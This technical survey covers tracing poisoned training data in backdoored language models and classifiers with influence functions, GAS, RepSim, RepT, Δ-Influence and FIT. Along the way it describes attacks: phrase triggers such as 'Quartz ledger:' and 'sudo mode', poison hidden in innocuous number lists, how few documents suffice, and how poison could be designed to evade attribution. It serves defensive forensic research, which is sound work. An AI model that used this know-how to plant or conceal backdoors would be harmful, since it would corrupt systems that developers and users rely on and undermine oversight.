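# Tracing poisoned training data when the trigger is unknown

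## Poisoned models, triggers and what attribution computes

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who can add or alter some training examples can give the model a behaviour its owner did not intend, without touching the training code or the finished weights. Language models are vulnerable because developers gather their text from sources that outsiders can write to: the public web for pretraining, and contractors and users for later stages. Training-data attribution scores each training example for its effect on a given model output, so an investigator who has seen a model misbehave can in principle trace the misbehaviour to the examples that caused it. However, a well-made poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, and the investigator may not know what that feature is.

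*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A developer fine-tunes a small open language model (trains it further on a narrow task) to name capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question, such as asking for the capital of Peru and adding that they think it is Quito, and the developer trains the model to answer Lima regardless. An attacker takes a fraction of the training examples, puts "Quartz ledger:" in front of each question, and changes the answer to match the user's guess. The resulting model still corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, unless the question opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it tells the user that Quito is right.

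Each example that the attacker altered is a *poisoned example*. The phrase is the *trigger*, and agreement with a wrong guess is the *payload*. The *backdoor* is the learned link from trigger to payload, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Khilar describes such a model by its attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, and it stays where it was before the attack, at about 0.88 in these models. An owner who tests the model on ordinary questions therefore sees nothing wrong. Guessing the phrase is also unrealistic. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model processes text), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6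 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length.

A trigger can be an ordinary phrase. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the name "James Bond". They took negative texts that mentioned him, labelled them positive, and mixed them into the training data. Models of 3 and 11 billion parameters then misclassified nearly all negative texts containing the name, across thirteen tasks that the attackers had not poisoned. Their accuracy on regular inputs did not suffer. In another version of the attack, every poisoned example had a correct label, so an annotator checking the labels would find no errors.

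A few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor because a network that learns its own features builds a detector for the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026) show this in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the data a hundredfold needs a trigger only about three times stronger, compared with ten times for a network with fixed features, and clean accuracy barely changes. Full-scale training runs are consistent with this result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

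The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attack. In those pretraining runs, the attack was meant to make the model output gibberish, and 100 poisoned documents were not enough. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. It reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of benign data. Even so, poison can be such a small share of the training data that it is hard to find afterwards. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

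An investigator also can't count on recognising a poisoned example by reading it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only outputs that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German, and a keyword search for the payload would have missed all of them. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Cases like this are why an investigator would want a method that scores examples by their effect on the model rather than by how they look.

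### What an influence score measures

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a large training set would take too much compute. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, can estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to machine learning for this purpose.

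Write $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, a number that is high when the model predicts the example badly, and $\theta^*$ for the parameters at the end of training. Suppose the developer had given $z$ slightly more weight in training. The final parameters would then have moved, and Koh and Liang show that to a first approximation they move in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$. Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient, the list of how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. To learn what this shift does to a query $q$, one multiplies it by the gradient of the query's loss. Removing $z$ means giving it less weight, which reverses the sign, and the influence score takes the form in which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the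 Influence*, write it:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta^*)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

With $n$ training examples, deleting $z$ should raise the loss on the query by about $\mathcal{I}(z, q)/n$. A positive score therefore marks an example that helped the model to produce the output in question. (Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign in front, because they report the effect of adding weight.)

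The last factor, the training-example gradient, records which parameters would have to change, and in which direction, for the model to predict that example better or worse. It doesn't depend on the query, so an investigator can compute the training gradients once, store them, and reuse them for every later query. This saves a lot of work for someone who has to try many candidate queries before finding a good one. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses this approach. An uncompressed gradient takes up 16 gigabytes per example for a model of 8 billion parameters, so most of the paper is about compressing the gradients, to less than 16 kilobytes per example in some of its tests.

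The inverse Hessian in the middle accounts for all the other training examples, and Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of their resistance. If the loss on the other examples rises steeply when the parameters move in some direction, a single example cannot have moved them far that way, and the inverse Hessian shrinks its contribution. A single example can have a large effect in directions where that loss hardly changes.

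The remaining term in the formula is the query gradient. For a language model, the query is a prompt together with an output, and its loss is high when the model assigns the output a low probability given the prompt. The gradient of this loss shows which parameters that probability depends on. The query enters the formula only through this gradient, so the gradient has to reflect whatever the investigator wants to find out.

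Koh and Liang's worked case, a logistic regression, shows exactly how a trigger can fail to be. Its inputs are lists of feature values $x$ with labels $y$ of plus or minus one, and the gradient of the loss on one input is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\, y\, x$$

where $\sigma$ is a function with values between 0 and 1. The gradient is the input itself, multiplied by a number. A feature that is absent from the input, with value zero, has a gradient of exactly zero, and the query then carries no information about the parameter attached to it. A large network is less tidy, because its parameters serve many purposes at once, but something similar should hold. Parameters that respond to "Quartz ledger:" have little bearing on the answer to a question without the phrase. An investigator who asks the poisoned model for the capital of Peru, gets Lima, and submits that pair as a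 query will receive a ranking of the examples that taught the model to answer Lima. The ranking may be perfectly accurate. It is about capitals, and the investigator wanted to know about the backdoor.

The scores can be unreliable even with the right query. Their derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss and that the Hessian has an inverse, and neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. The standard repair, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of an approximate Hessian. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work has shown that such repairs shift the score away from the effect of deleting an example. They also note that the effect of deleting one example can itself miss what a group of examples does together. If an investigator deletes one of 250 poisoned documents, the other 249 may well sustain the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues' number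 lists present a related difficulty, because the effect of the poisoned examples there depended on clean ones.

Clean training examples can also get high scores. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the examples that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and checked whether influence scores identified those examples. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always have the property, because an example can score high by sharing some other feature with the query. Similarly, if a prompt containing the trigger asks about Peru, clean examples about Peru can score high.

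### An example in two dimensions

The dependence on the query is easy to calculate in an invented case with two parameters, where the first coordinate of every gradient represents the ordinary task and the second represents the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use the same two features in a regression model that they offer as an explanation of their results. Setting the Hessian to the identity matrix removes it from the formula. Sindlinger and colleagues test a method of this kind, called GradSim, and also scale every gradient to length one so that a few very long gradients cannot dominate the ranking. With this scaling, the score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

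A clean training example has the gradient (1, 0.1), nearly all ordinary task. A poisoned one has (0.2, 1). The investigator tries three queries.

| Query | Query gradient | Score of clean example | Score of poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered | (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.20 |
| Triggered | (0.2, 1) | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Weakly triggered | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The untriggered query ranks the poisoned example last, and a better attribution method wouldn't help, because the score is correct for that query. The triggered query reverses the order. A weakly triggered query, which might come from a prompt that resembles the trigger and brings out only part of the payload, gives the poisoned example a fairly high score of 0.73 but still ranks the clean one above it. In a training set with 100,000 clean examples like this one, the poisoned example would rank 100,001st. For it to rank first,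 the query's trigger coordinate has to exceed about 0.91 times its task coordinate.

Two changes to the calculation would make the weak query work. One is to subtract one query's scores from another's, as Sindlinger and colleagues do when they rank training examples by the difference between their scores for two sequences that differ only in the property of interest. Subtracting the scores for the untriggered query from those for the weakly triggered one gives the clean example −0.13 and the poisoned one 0.53. One of the two queries must still contain at least part of the trigger, so subtraction makes better use of a weak query but cannot replace one.

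The other option is to put the Hessian back. Few training examples contain the trigger, so the training loss should be fairly flat in the trigger direction, and the inverse Hessian then magnifies that direction. Suppose the curvature there is 0.04, compared with 1 for the ordinary task. For the weakly triggered query, the clean example now scores 0.67 and the poisoned one 0.97. For the untriggered query, the correction lowers the poisoned example's score from 0.20 to 0.04. A better approximation of the Hessian can therefore amplify a faint trace of the trigger in the query gradient, but it doesn't help when the gradient contains no trace.

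### Where an investigation can start

Investigators start with varying amounts of a triggered query. In the most favourable case, they have the exact input and output of an incident because a user or a monitoring system caught the model misbehaving and kept the text. They do not need to know which words in the prompt were the trigger, since the text contains them and the gradient will reflect them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests backdoor attribution this way, starting with a prompt that elicits the behaviour. A traceback system that Shan and colleagues published in 2022 also starts from a known failure.

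Sometimes the investigator suspects a payload but doesn't know the trigger. For example, the owner of a coding model may have reason to think that it writes insecure code under some unknown condition. The investigator can still build a query by attaching the suspected output to an ordinary prompt. This query shares its output with the poisoned examples, but also with any clean examples that contain similar text, and it lacks the trigger. In the two-dimensional example, it is a weakly triggered query at best. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) replaces the single query with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, found for instance with a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations). The paper reports results comparable to those of classical influence functions with much less computation. This method suits an investigator who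 can describe the payload in general terms, but it does not by itself identify the condition under which the payload appears. If the payload is also common in clean data, that condition may be the only thing that distinguishes the poisoned examples.

An investigator may also have neither. Khilar assumes an auditor who receives a fine-tuned model with no hint that it contains a backdoor. The auditor can't use attribution until some other method has produced a candidate, and the model may not have a backdoor at all.

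In all these cases the investigator has the model's weights, which are needed to compute gradients, and its training data. Many defenders have less. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, assumes a defender with the weights but no training data, because the attacker may have deleted the poisoned part or the model may be a public release. That defender's goal is to recover the trigger, whereas an investigator with the data would use the trigger to find the poisoned examples. For that purpose, anything that sets off the payload through the same parameters might work as well as the true trigger. Some investigators will also have checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and logs of the prompts and outputs from its use.

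It makes sense to start with evidence of real misbehaviour and turn to guesswork only when that runs out. If there is an incident, its text is the query. If not, the logs come next, because an attacker who has used the backdoor has left the true trigger in them. If the logs are missing or clean, the investigator has to produce a triggered query. The first method to try is a trigger search, an automated hunt for inputs that bring out a suspected payload. The next is to examine the model's memory and weights, which may retain pieces of the poisoned text or traces of the trigger. Red-teaming follows, in which people or other models try to provoke the misbehaviour through ordinary use. The training data comes last, because the investigator has to look for the poison there without a query.

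## Tracing poison when a triggered example is in hand

A query recovered by other means is unlikely to trace poison better than the text of a real incident, so results with incident text are roughly an upper bound on results with recovered queries. The incident results vary widely between methods, even though the query is perfect.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) presents a traceback system for image and malware classifiers. It takes the model, the training data and procedure, and one misclassification, consisting of the exact input the attacker submitted and the wrong label the model gave. The investigator doesn't need to know what kind of attack took place. The researchers first tried plain influence functions on a simple backdoor, in which a yellow square makes the model assign any photograph to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training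 photographs, precision and recall both stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four graphics processors.

They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect: a single poisoned example contributes too little to measure reliably. Their own system therefore sorts the training data into groups and eliminates the innocent ones. For each training example, it computes the gradient that would make the model forget that example, which here means giving equal probability to every class. A clustering algorithm then splits the data into two groups with similar gradients. Next, the system fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group while keeping its answers on the rest, and runs the attacker's input through the copy. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the original model, $\mathcal{F}^-$ for the copy, and $(x_a, y_a)$ for the attacker's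 input and the wrong label. The group counts as innocent if

$$\ell(\mathcal{F}^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(\mathcal{F}(x_a), y_a)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. In words, the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's label as the original was. The system discards the innocent group, splits what remains, and repeats until it finds nothing more to discard. Whatever is left is presumed to be the poison.

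Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassifications for each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in all nine. For the yellow square on CIFAR-10, precision was 99.5%, recall was 98.9%, and a trace took 11 minutes. Recall was lower, at 97.1%, for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, but the poisoned photographs that the system missed contributed little to the attack. When the researchers left them out and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

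The system doesn't use the attacker's input for clustering, only for a pass-or-fail test on each group. This test can work with a much less informative query than ranking every training example would require. A query that elicits the payload only weakly might be enough, provided that forgetting the poison visibly weakens the payload further. An untriggered query would not work, because forgetting clean data would make the model less confident in an ordinary correct answer, but forgetting the poison would not. The system would then mistake the poison for clean data.

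These figures may not carry over to a language model, for two reasons. First, the attacks that changed labels poisoned 10% of the training data, so splitting the data in two had a good chance of separating the poison. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would be a tiny fraction of one of the groups. Second, the innocence test assumes that clean data does not support the attack. Clarke and colleagues say that clean lists do support their number-list backdoor, because the model cannot learn from the poisoned lists alone that the user's name matters. It learns this from the contrast with other users' lists. Forgetting those clean lists might well weaken the backdoor, and the test would then count them as poisoned.

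### Why well-learned poison gets low scores

Besides the group effect, plain influence scores have a more specific fault that is fairly easy to repair. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) reported it in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as aeroplanes. These networks always classified new zeros as aeroplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified them more or less at random, so the added images were clearly responsible. But with a new zero as the query, none of the four standard attribution methods they tried consistently ranked the training zeros among the top five examples, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest.

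The cause is that the networks had learned the zeros too well. By the chain rule, the gradient of an example's loss is a product,

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

where $a$ is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability. When the model predicts an example confidently and correctly, changing $a$ slightly makes almost no difference to the loss, so the left-hand factor is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. An influence score is proportional to the length of the training example's gradient. Confidently predicted examples therefore get low scores regardless of what they taught the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

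The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ in the logistic-regression gradient shows how large the effect can be. If the model is moderately confident on an example, with $y\,\theta^\top x = 2$, the factor is about 0.12. If it is very confident, with a value of 7, the factor is about 0.0009. Two examples with identical features would then have scores that differ by a factor of 130. Poisoned examples tend to get the low scores, because a trigger is usually a simple, repeated feature that a network learns early, and each poisoned example helps lower the loss on the others. In the frog experiment, the loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs.

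The repair is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to a method that adds up gradient products over the course of training, this gives *gradient aggregated similarity*, or GAS:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z, q) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t),\ \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of checkpoints, $\theta_t$ the parameters at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, and $b$ the number of examples per training step. GAS no longer uses the inverse Hessian. It is a weighted sum, over the checkpoints, of the cosine similarity from the two-dimensional example in the previous section. The checkpoints matter because a poisoned example's gradient must line up with the query's at some point in training for the attack to work, but not necessarily at the end. A careful attacker could design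 the poison so that its final gradients look harmless. An investigator who has only the finished model can compute only the last term of the sum.

In the frog experiment, dividing by length raised the AUPRC by up to 25 times, depending on the method. The five top-ranked examples were now consistently zeros, and GAS did best by a wide margin. Across attacks on image, speech and text models, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that GAS often found all the poisoned examples without flagging a clean one. They also recommend scaling each layer separately. In one of their image models, two layers with 0.04% of the parameters accounted for more than half of the length of the query gradient, so a backdoor in other layers could easily be missed.

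### Changing the query and watching the scores

An investigator can also keep the same attribution method and vary the query. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified image and scores every training example with EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian fairly accurately. It then pairs the image with a random label, distorts it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and computes the scores again. The altered query no longer shows the attack, so the poisoned examples' scores should drop. Clean examples' scores also change, but in no consistent direction. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags a training example if its score falls sharply under nearly all of them.

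Δ-Influence was tested only on image classifiers. With 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and a small patch as the trigger, EK-FAC alone had a precision of 2.8% and a recall of 67.1%. Δ-Influence raised these to 17.6% and 99.1%. It still flagged around 2,300 clean images along with 496 poisoned ones, but a classifier can do without that many clean images. Retraining without the images Δ-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with three for EK-FAC alone.

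The researchers also tested each alteration separately. In the same test, changing only the label caught 97.5% of the poisoned images with 4.0% precision, while distorting only the image caught 68.9% with 14.4% precision. Most of the detection therefore comes from changing the label, and distorting the image mainly reduces false positives. A comparable procedure for a language model would score training examples against the incident, first with the output the model gave and then with outputs it should have given, and look for examples whose scores drop sharply. None of the language-model tests below includes such a procedure.

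### Results on language models

Much of the evidence on language models comes from one group and is unfavorable to influence functions. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode". Some of the fine-tuned models learned one trigger, and others learned three or five. They then used a triggered request as the query and checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same trigger. Three of the methods they compared use gradients: two influence-function approximations and a version without the Hessian. The fourth, representation similarity (RepSim), instead compares the model's internal activations on the query with its activations on each training example.

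| Top-ranked example has the query's trigger | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, gradient methods | 72–73% | 33–52% | 26–43% |
| Llama 2 7B, RepSim | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, gradient methods | 79–82% | 31–39% | 16–20% |
| Mistral 7B, RepSim | 100% | 100% | 96% |

With five equally common triggers, picking a poisoned example at random would be right 20% of the time, so on Mistral the gradient methods could no longer tell the triggers apart. But all the triggers led to the same payload, compliance with a harmful request, and the test counts a poisoned example with a different trigger as an error. Some of the errors may therefore have been poisoned examples from another backdoor, which would still be useful to an investigator.

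The group repeated the comparison in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* with a harder case. They took 5,000 ordinary instructions, put the letters "TY" in front of 5% of them, and changed the sentiment of the responses. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, gradient methods had an AUPRC between 0.04 and 0.11, where a random ranking would score about 0.05. Scaling the gradients didn't help. LESS, which already compares gradients by their cosine, reached 0.11 at best. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned examples looked like the clean ones apart from two letters and a change of tone. When they planted factual errors instead, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, gradient methods did much better, with influence functions reaching 0.41 to 0.66.

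Their own method, RepT, had an AUPRC of 1.00 on the "TY" backdoor in all three models. It describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the network: the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the text so far, and the gradient at the first token of the response. The gradient is taken with respect to the activation at that token, not the parameters, and gives the direction in which changing the activation would make that response more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the query's description and the training example's. Pooling information from all tokens made the results worse.

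*IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses influence functions to find and suppress toxic training text, instead claims, citing earlier work, that influence functions outperform both representation similarity and gradient similarity. It approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC, while the 2024 test used cruder approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues show that damping can reduce the inverse Hessian to little more than a constant, in which case their influence functions amounted to gradient matching. A better Hessian approximation might therefore help, but EK-FAC alone did poorly on the image backdoors above, so it is unlikely to close the whole gap.

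The same researchers also object, more basically, that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. This argument is weak, because an influence score depends on the direction of a change as well as its length. RepSim has a limitation too, because activations can match when the model represents two texts similarly, even if the training example had no effect. These tests do not detect this, since they measure only whether the top-ranked examples are poisoned. A high RepSim score is therefore not evidence that deleting the example would change anything, though this hardly matters to an investigator looking for poison.

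Tests on larger models have so far covered related problems, not triggers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of harmless and openly harmful examples. Of the 100 training examples that RepT ranked highest, 98.5% were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS, while influence functions ran out of memory. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. It collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their average gradient similarity to those answers. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 60.4% of the time on a Qwen model (50% would be chance).

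Even the separation measured in the Mistral model would not be enough to isolate rare poison. Suppose that 250 poisoned examples were hidden among 100,000 clean ones, and that the two groups' scores were separated as well as in that model and followed bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that caught half of the poison would also flag about 6,000 clean examples. The method is at least fast, because it uses only the last four blocks of the network and drops the Hessian. It processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight processors, so an investigator could rerun it after finding better queries.

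Attribution from a known incident therefore works very well in small, controlled settings. The language-model results cover models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, with fixed trigger strings. None of these studies traced a backdoor to poison in a pretraining corpus, where poisoned examples can be thousands of times rarer.

### What to put in the query

The choice of output tokens probably matters most. A query's loss is the sum of the losses on its output tokens, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and every token the model would have written anyway adds ordinary-task gradient. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, suppose the payload's first token has the triggered query's gradient, (0.2, 1), and each ordinary token adds (0.1, 0). If the query includes ten ordinary tokens, the clean example overtakes the poisoned one, scoring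 0.83 against 0.78.

Including the whole payload isn't ideal either, because once a model has begun a fixed sentence, the earlier words are usually enough to predict the rest, with or without the trigger in the prompt. The trigger has most of its effect at the point where the output departs from what the model would otherwise have written. In the "TY" experiment that point was the start of the response, because the payload affected the whole reply, and this may be why the first response token worked so well. For a model that writes insecure code, it could be a function call 200 tokens in. The investigator can look for this point by giving the model the same output after a thoroughly reworded prompt. If the rewording has removed the trigger, the payload begins where a token suddenly becomes much less likely. Ideally the same restriction would apply to the training examples, but nobody knows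 in advance where the payload is in those.

The output should be one that the poisoned model produced. Reddy and colleagues found that gradient similarity does not always carry over from one model's responses to another's, so using a payload written by hand or copied from a different model is risky. A poisoned training example is also not a safe substitute for an incident. Li, Li and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, an attack that hides faint patterns in correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, tracing from a misclassified test image found enough of the poison to remove the attack completely, but after tracing from a known poisoned training image, the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, both starting points worked. Witches' Brew is unusual in that the attacker's input at test time doesn't contain the pattern found in the training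 images. For backdoors that use the same trigger in training and at test time, the researchers expect a training example to work.

### How many queries, and which to combine

Using more queries improves precision, up to a point. With a patch trigger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Δ-Influence had a precision of 49.0% with one misclassified image as the query, 66.7% with five and 67.2% with ten, and recall was 100% throughout. For a subtler trigger spread over the whole image, precision rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. How the queries were combined mattered as much as their number. Averaging EK-FAC scores over ten queries raised its precision on the patch trigger from 22.1% to 26.6%, while keeping only the training examples that scored highly consistently across queries raised it to 48.9%.

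Using several queries should help because averaging their gradients shrinks the parts they don't share. Take five queries like the weakly triggered one in the earlier example, (0.7, 0.5), on five unrelated subjects, and suppose the gradients for different subjects are at right angles. In the average, the trigger part is still 0.5, but the part for each subject shrinks to 0.14. A clean example on one of the subjects now scores 0.32 and a poisoned one 0.88. The queries should therefore share the trigger and as little else as possible. Anything else that all the prompts have in common, such as a question format, does not average out, so ten incidents that all involve the capital of Peru are not much better than one.

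This evidence suggests that around five varied queries would be a reasonable target, although it comes from image classifiers. Each query's gradient should also be scaled to length one before averaging. A working backdoor makes the model almost certain of the payload, so the low-loss penalty applies to the queries too. Without scaling, the incident in which the model was least sure of the payload would dominate the average.

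Averaging assumes that the queries share a trigger. If five incidents came from five backdoors with unrelated gradients, the average query would have a similarity of only 0.45 to the poison behind each incident, while a separate query could reach 1. Requiring agreement would be worse, returning nothing because no training example would score highly on all five. Even separate queries do not solve the problem for gradient methods. In the test by Li, Zhao and colleagues, each query had a single trigger, but accuracy still fell when the model had learned several. RepSim was much less affected, which suggests that an investigator could compare the model's activations across incidents and pool only the incidents whose activations are close together.

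### Queries with only part of the trigger

A search for an unknown trigger will often find only a fragment or an approximation of it. The experiments described here don't measure how much attribution suffers as a result, because none of them varied the amount of the trigger in the query and tracked the ranking.

In the closest test, Li, Li and colleagues distorted the image and kept the attacker's label, since some distortions damage the trigger. The test looked for poisoned examples whose scores fell, and it missed 31% of them for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and 74% for the trigger spread over the whole image. So for many poisoned examples, the score did not drop reliably while the payload stayed in place. This may be encouraging for someone with a damaged trigger and the right payload. But flipping or rotating a photograph can leave a patch recognisable, and the researchers did not report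 how often the distorted images still set off the backdoor.

The two-dimensional example suggests that the ranking would get worse suddenly, because the poisoned example falls behind all the clean ones at the same threshold. An investigator with an imperfect trigger could get an almost perfect ranking or a useless one, even though the queries that produce them might look much the same.

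## Screening logged prompts for inputs that already carry the trigger

If someone has already given the model the real trigger and nobody noticed, an investigator doesn't have to work with a damaged one. An attacker may have used the backdoor while the developer was logging prompts, or a user may have reported an odd answer that the developer took for an ordinary mistake. Test sets may also contain the trigger, because developers often make them by setting aside part of the training data. If 250 examples in a dataset are poisoned and the developer sets aside a tenth of it, about 25 triggered inputs end up in the test set. A speech dataset that Hammoudeh and Lowd used contained 30 poisoned recordings for each attack, and a random split put between two and nine of them in the validation set.

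In these cases the investigator has a triggered query but can't tell it apart from thousands of ordinary ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd pick it out with FIT, a framework for identifying targets. A target is an input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, which for a backdoor means any input containing the trigger. FIT relies on GAS, the cosine-based influence score that they also use to trace a known incident.

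### From influence scores to a ranking of prompts

An ordinary output usually depends on many training examples that each contribute a little, and on very few that contribute a lot. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs them to affect the target strongly enough to change the output. The training examples' scores for a target therefore tend to have a heavy upper tail, with a separate cluster at the top. FIT looks for prompts with this pattern.

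It begins by computing the GAS score of every training example for every candidate prompt. The investigator pairs each prompt with the output the model actually gave, so nobody has to know beforehand whether that output was wrong. For one prompt and $n$ training examples, the result is a list of scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$. FIT then converts each score into an anomaly score,

$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \mathrm{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

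where $Q$ measures how spread out the scores are. The usual choices would be the mean and the standard deviation, but the poison distorts both. Suppose that 10,000 clean examples have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 150 poisoned examples all score 8. The poison raises the overall standard deviation to about 1.4, and its own anomaly score drops from 8 to 5.7. The median hardly moves in this case, and neither does $Q$, which is defined as

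$$Q(v) = c \cdot \{\,|v_i - v_l| : i < l\,\}_{(r)}$$

To compute $Q$, one lists the gaps between all pairs of scores, sorts them, and takes the one about a quarter of the way up, scaled by a constant $c \approx 2.22$. The constant makes $Q$ agree with the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found that clean examples' scores roughly did. They prefer $Q$ to the better-known median absolute deviation partly because $Q$ doesn't assume symmetric scores, and poison adds outliers on only one side.

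A prompt's tail heaviness is its $k$-th largest anomaly score. FIT ranks the prompts by this number, and the investigator examines the ones at the top. Using the $k$-th largest score instead of the largest helps keep a prompt from ranking high just because it closely resembles one or two clean training examples. However, it also makes an attack with fewer than $k$ poisoned examples hard to detect. If nine poisoned examples have anomaly scores of 20 and $k$ is 10, FIT uses the tenth score, which belongs to a clean example and might be about 4.

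The exact value of $k$ made little difference when the attack used well over $k$ poisoned examples. For a text attack with 50 poisoned examples, changing $k$ from 1 to 25 moved the AUPRC by at most 2.1%. Backdoors in language models have mostly taken hundreds of examples to plant, so $k = 10$ should be small enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect FIT to miss very large attacks, where around 10% of the training data is poisoned, because examples that common are no longer outliers.

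### Four attacks on classifiers

They tested FIT on four published attacks, two of which are backdoors. In the speech backdoor, a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes a model classify a spoken digit as the next one up. In the image backdoor, the trigger is one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern. The other two attacks have no trigger, and each targets a single unaltered input. One adds 50 poisoned examples to 67,349 clean ones from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, to make the language model RoBERTa misclassify one short review. The other adds 50 subtly altered but correctly labelled photographs to make a model misclassify one photograph.

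For comparison, Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked the same candidates by simpler measures. One was the model's confidence in its output, ranked from highest to lowest or the reverse. Another was the distance between the model's internal representations of the candidate and its $k$-th nearest training example, again in either order. The table gives the range of AUPRC across the versions of each attack. Layer-wise GAS scales each layer's gradient separately.

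| Attack | Poisoned examples | Targets among candidates | FIT with GAS | FIT with layer-wise GAS | Best simple measure on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 | 10 of 230 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.18–0.27 (most confident) |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 35 of 285 | 0.78–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.30–1.00 (farthest) |
| Single film review | 50 | 1 of 126 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.04–0.75 (nearest) |
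| Single photograph | 50 | 1 of 451 | 0.72–0.90 | 0.33–0.62 | 0.07–0.37 (nearest) |

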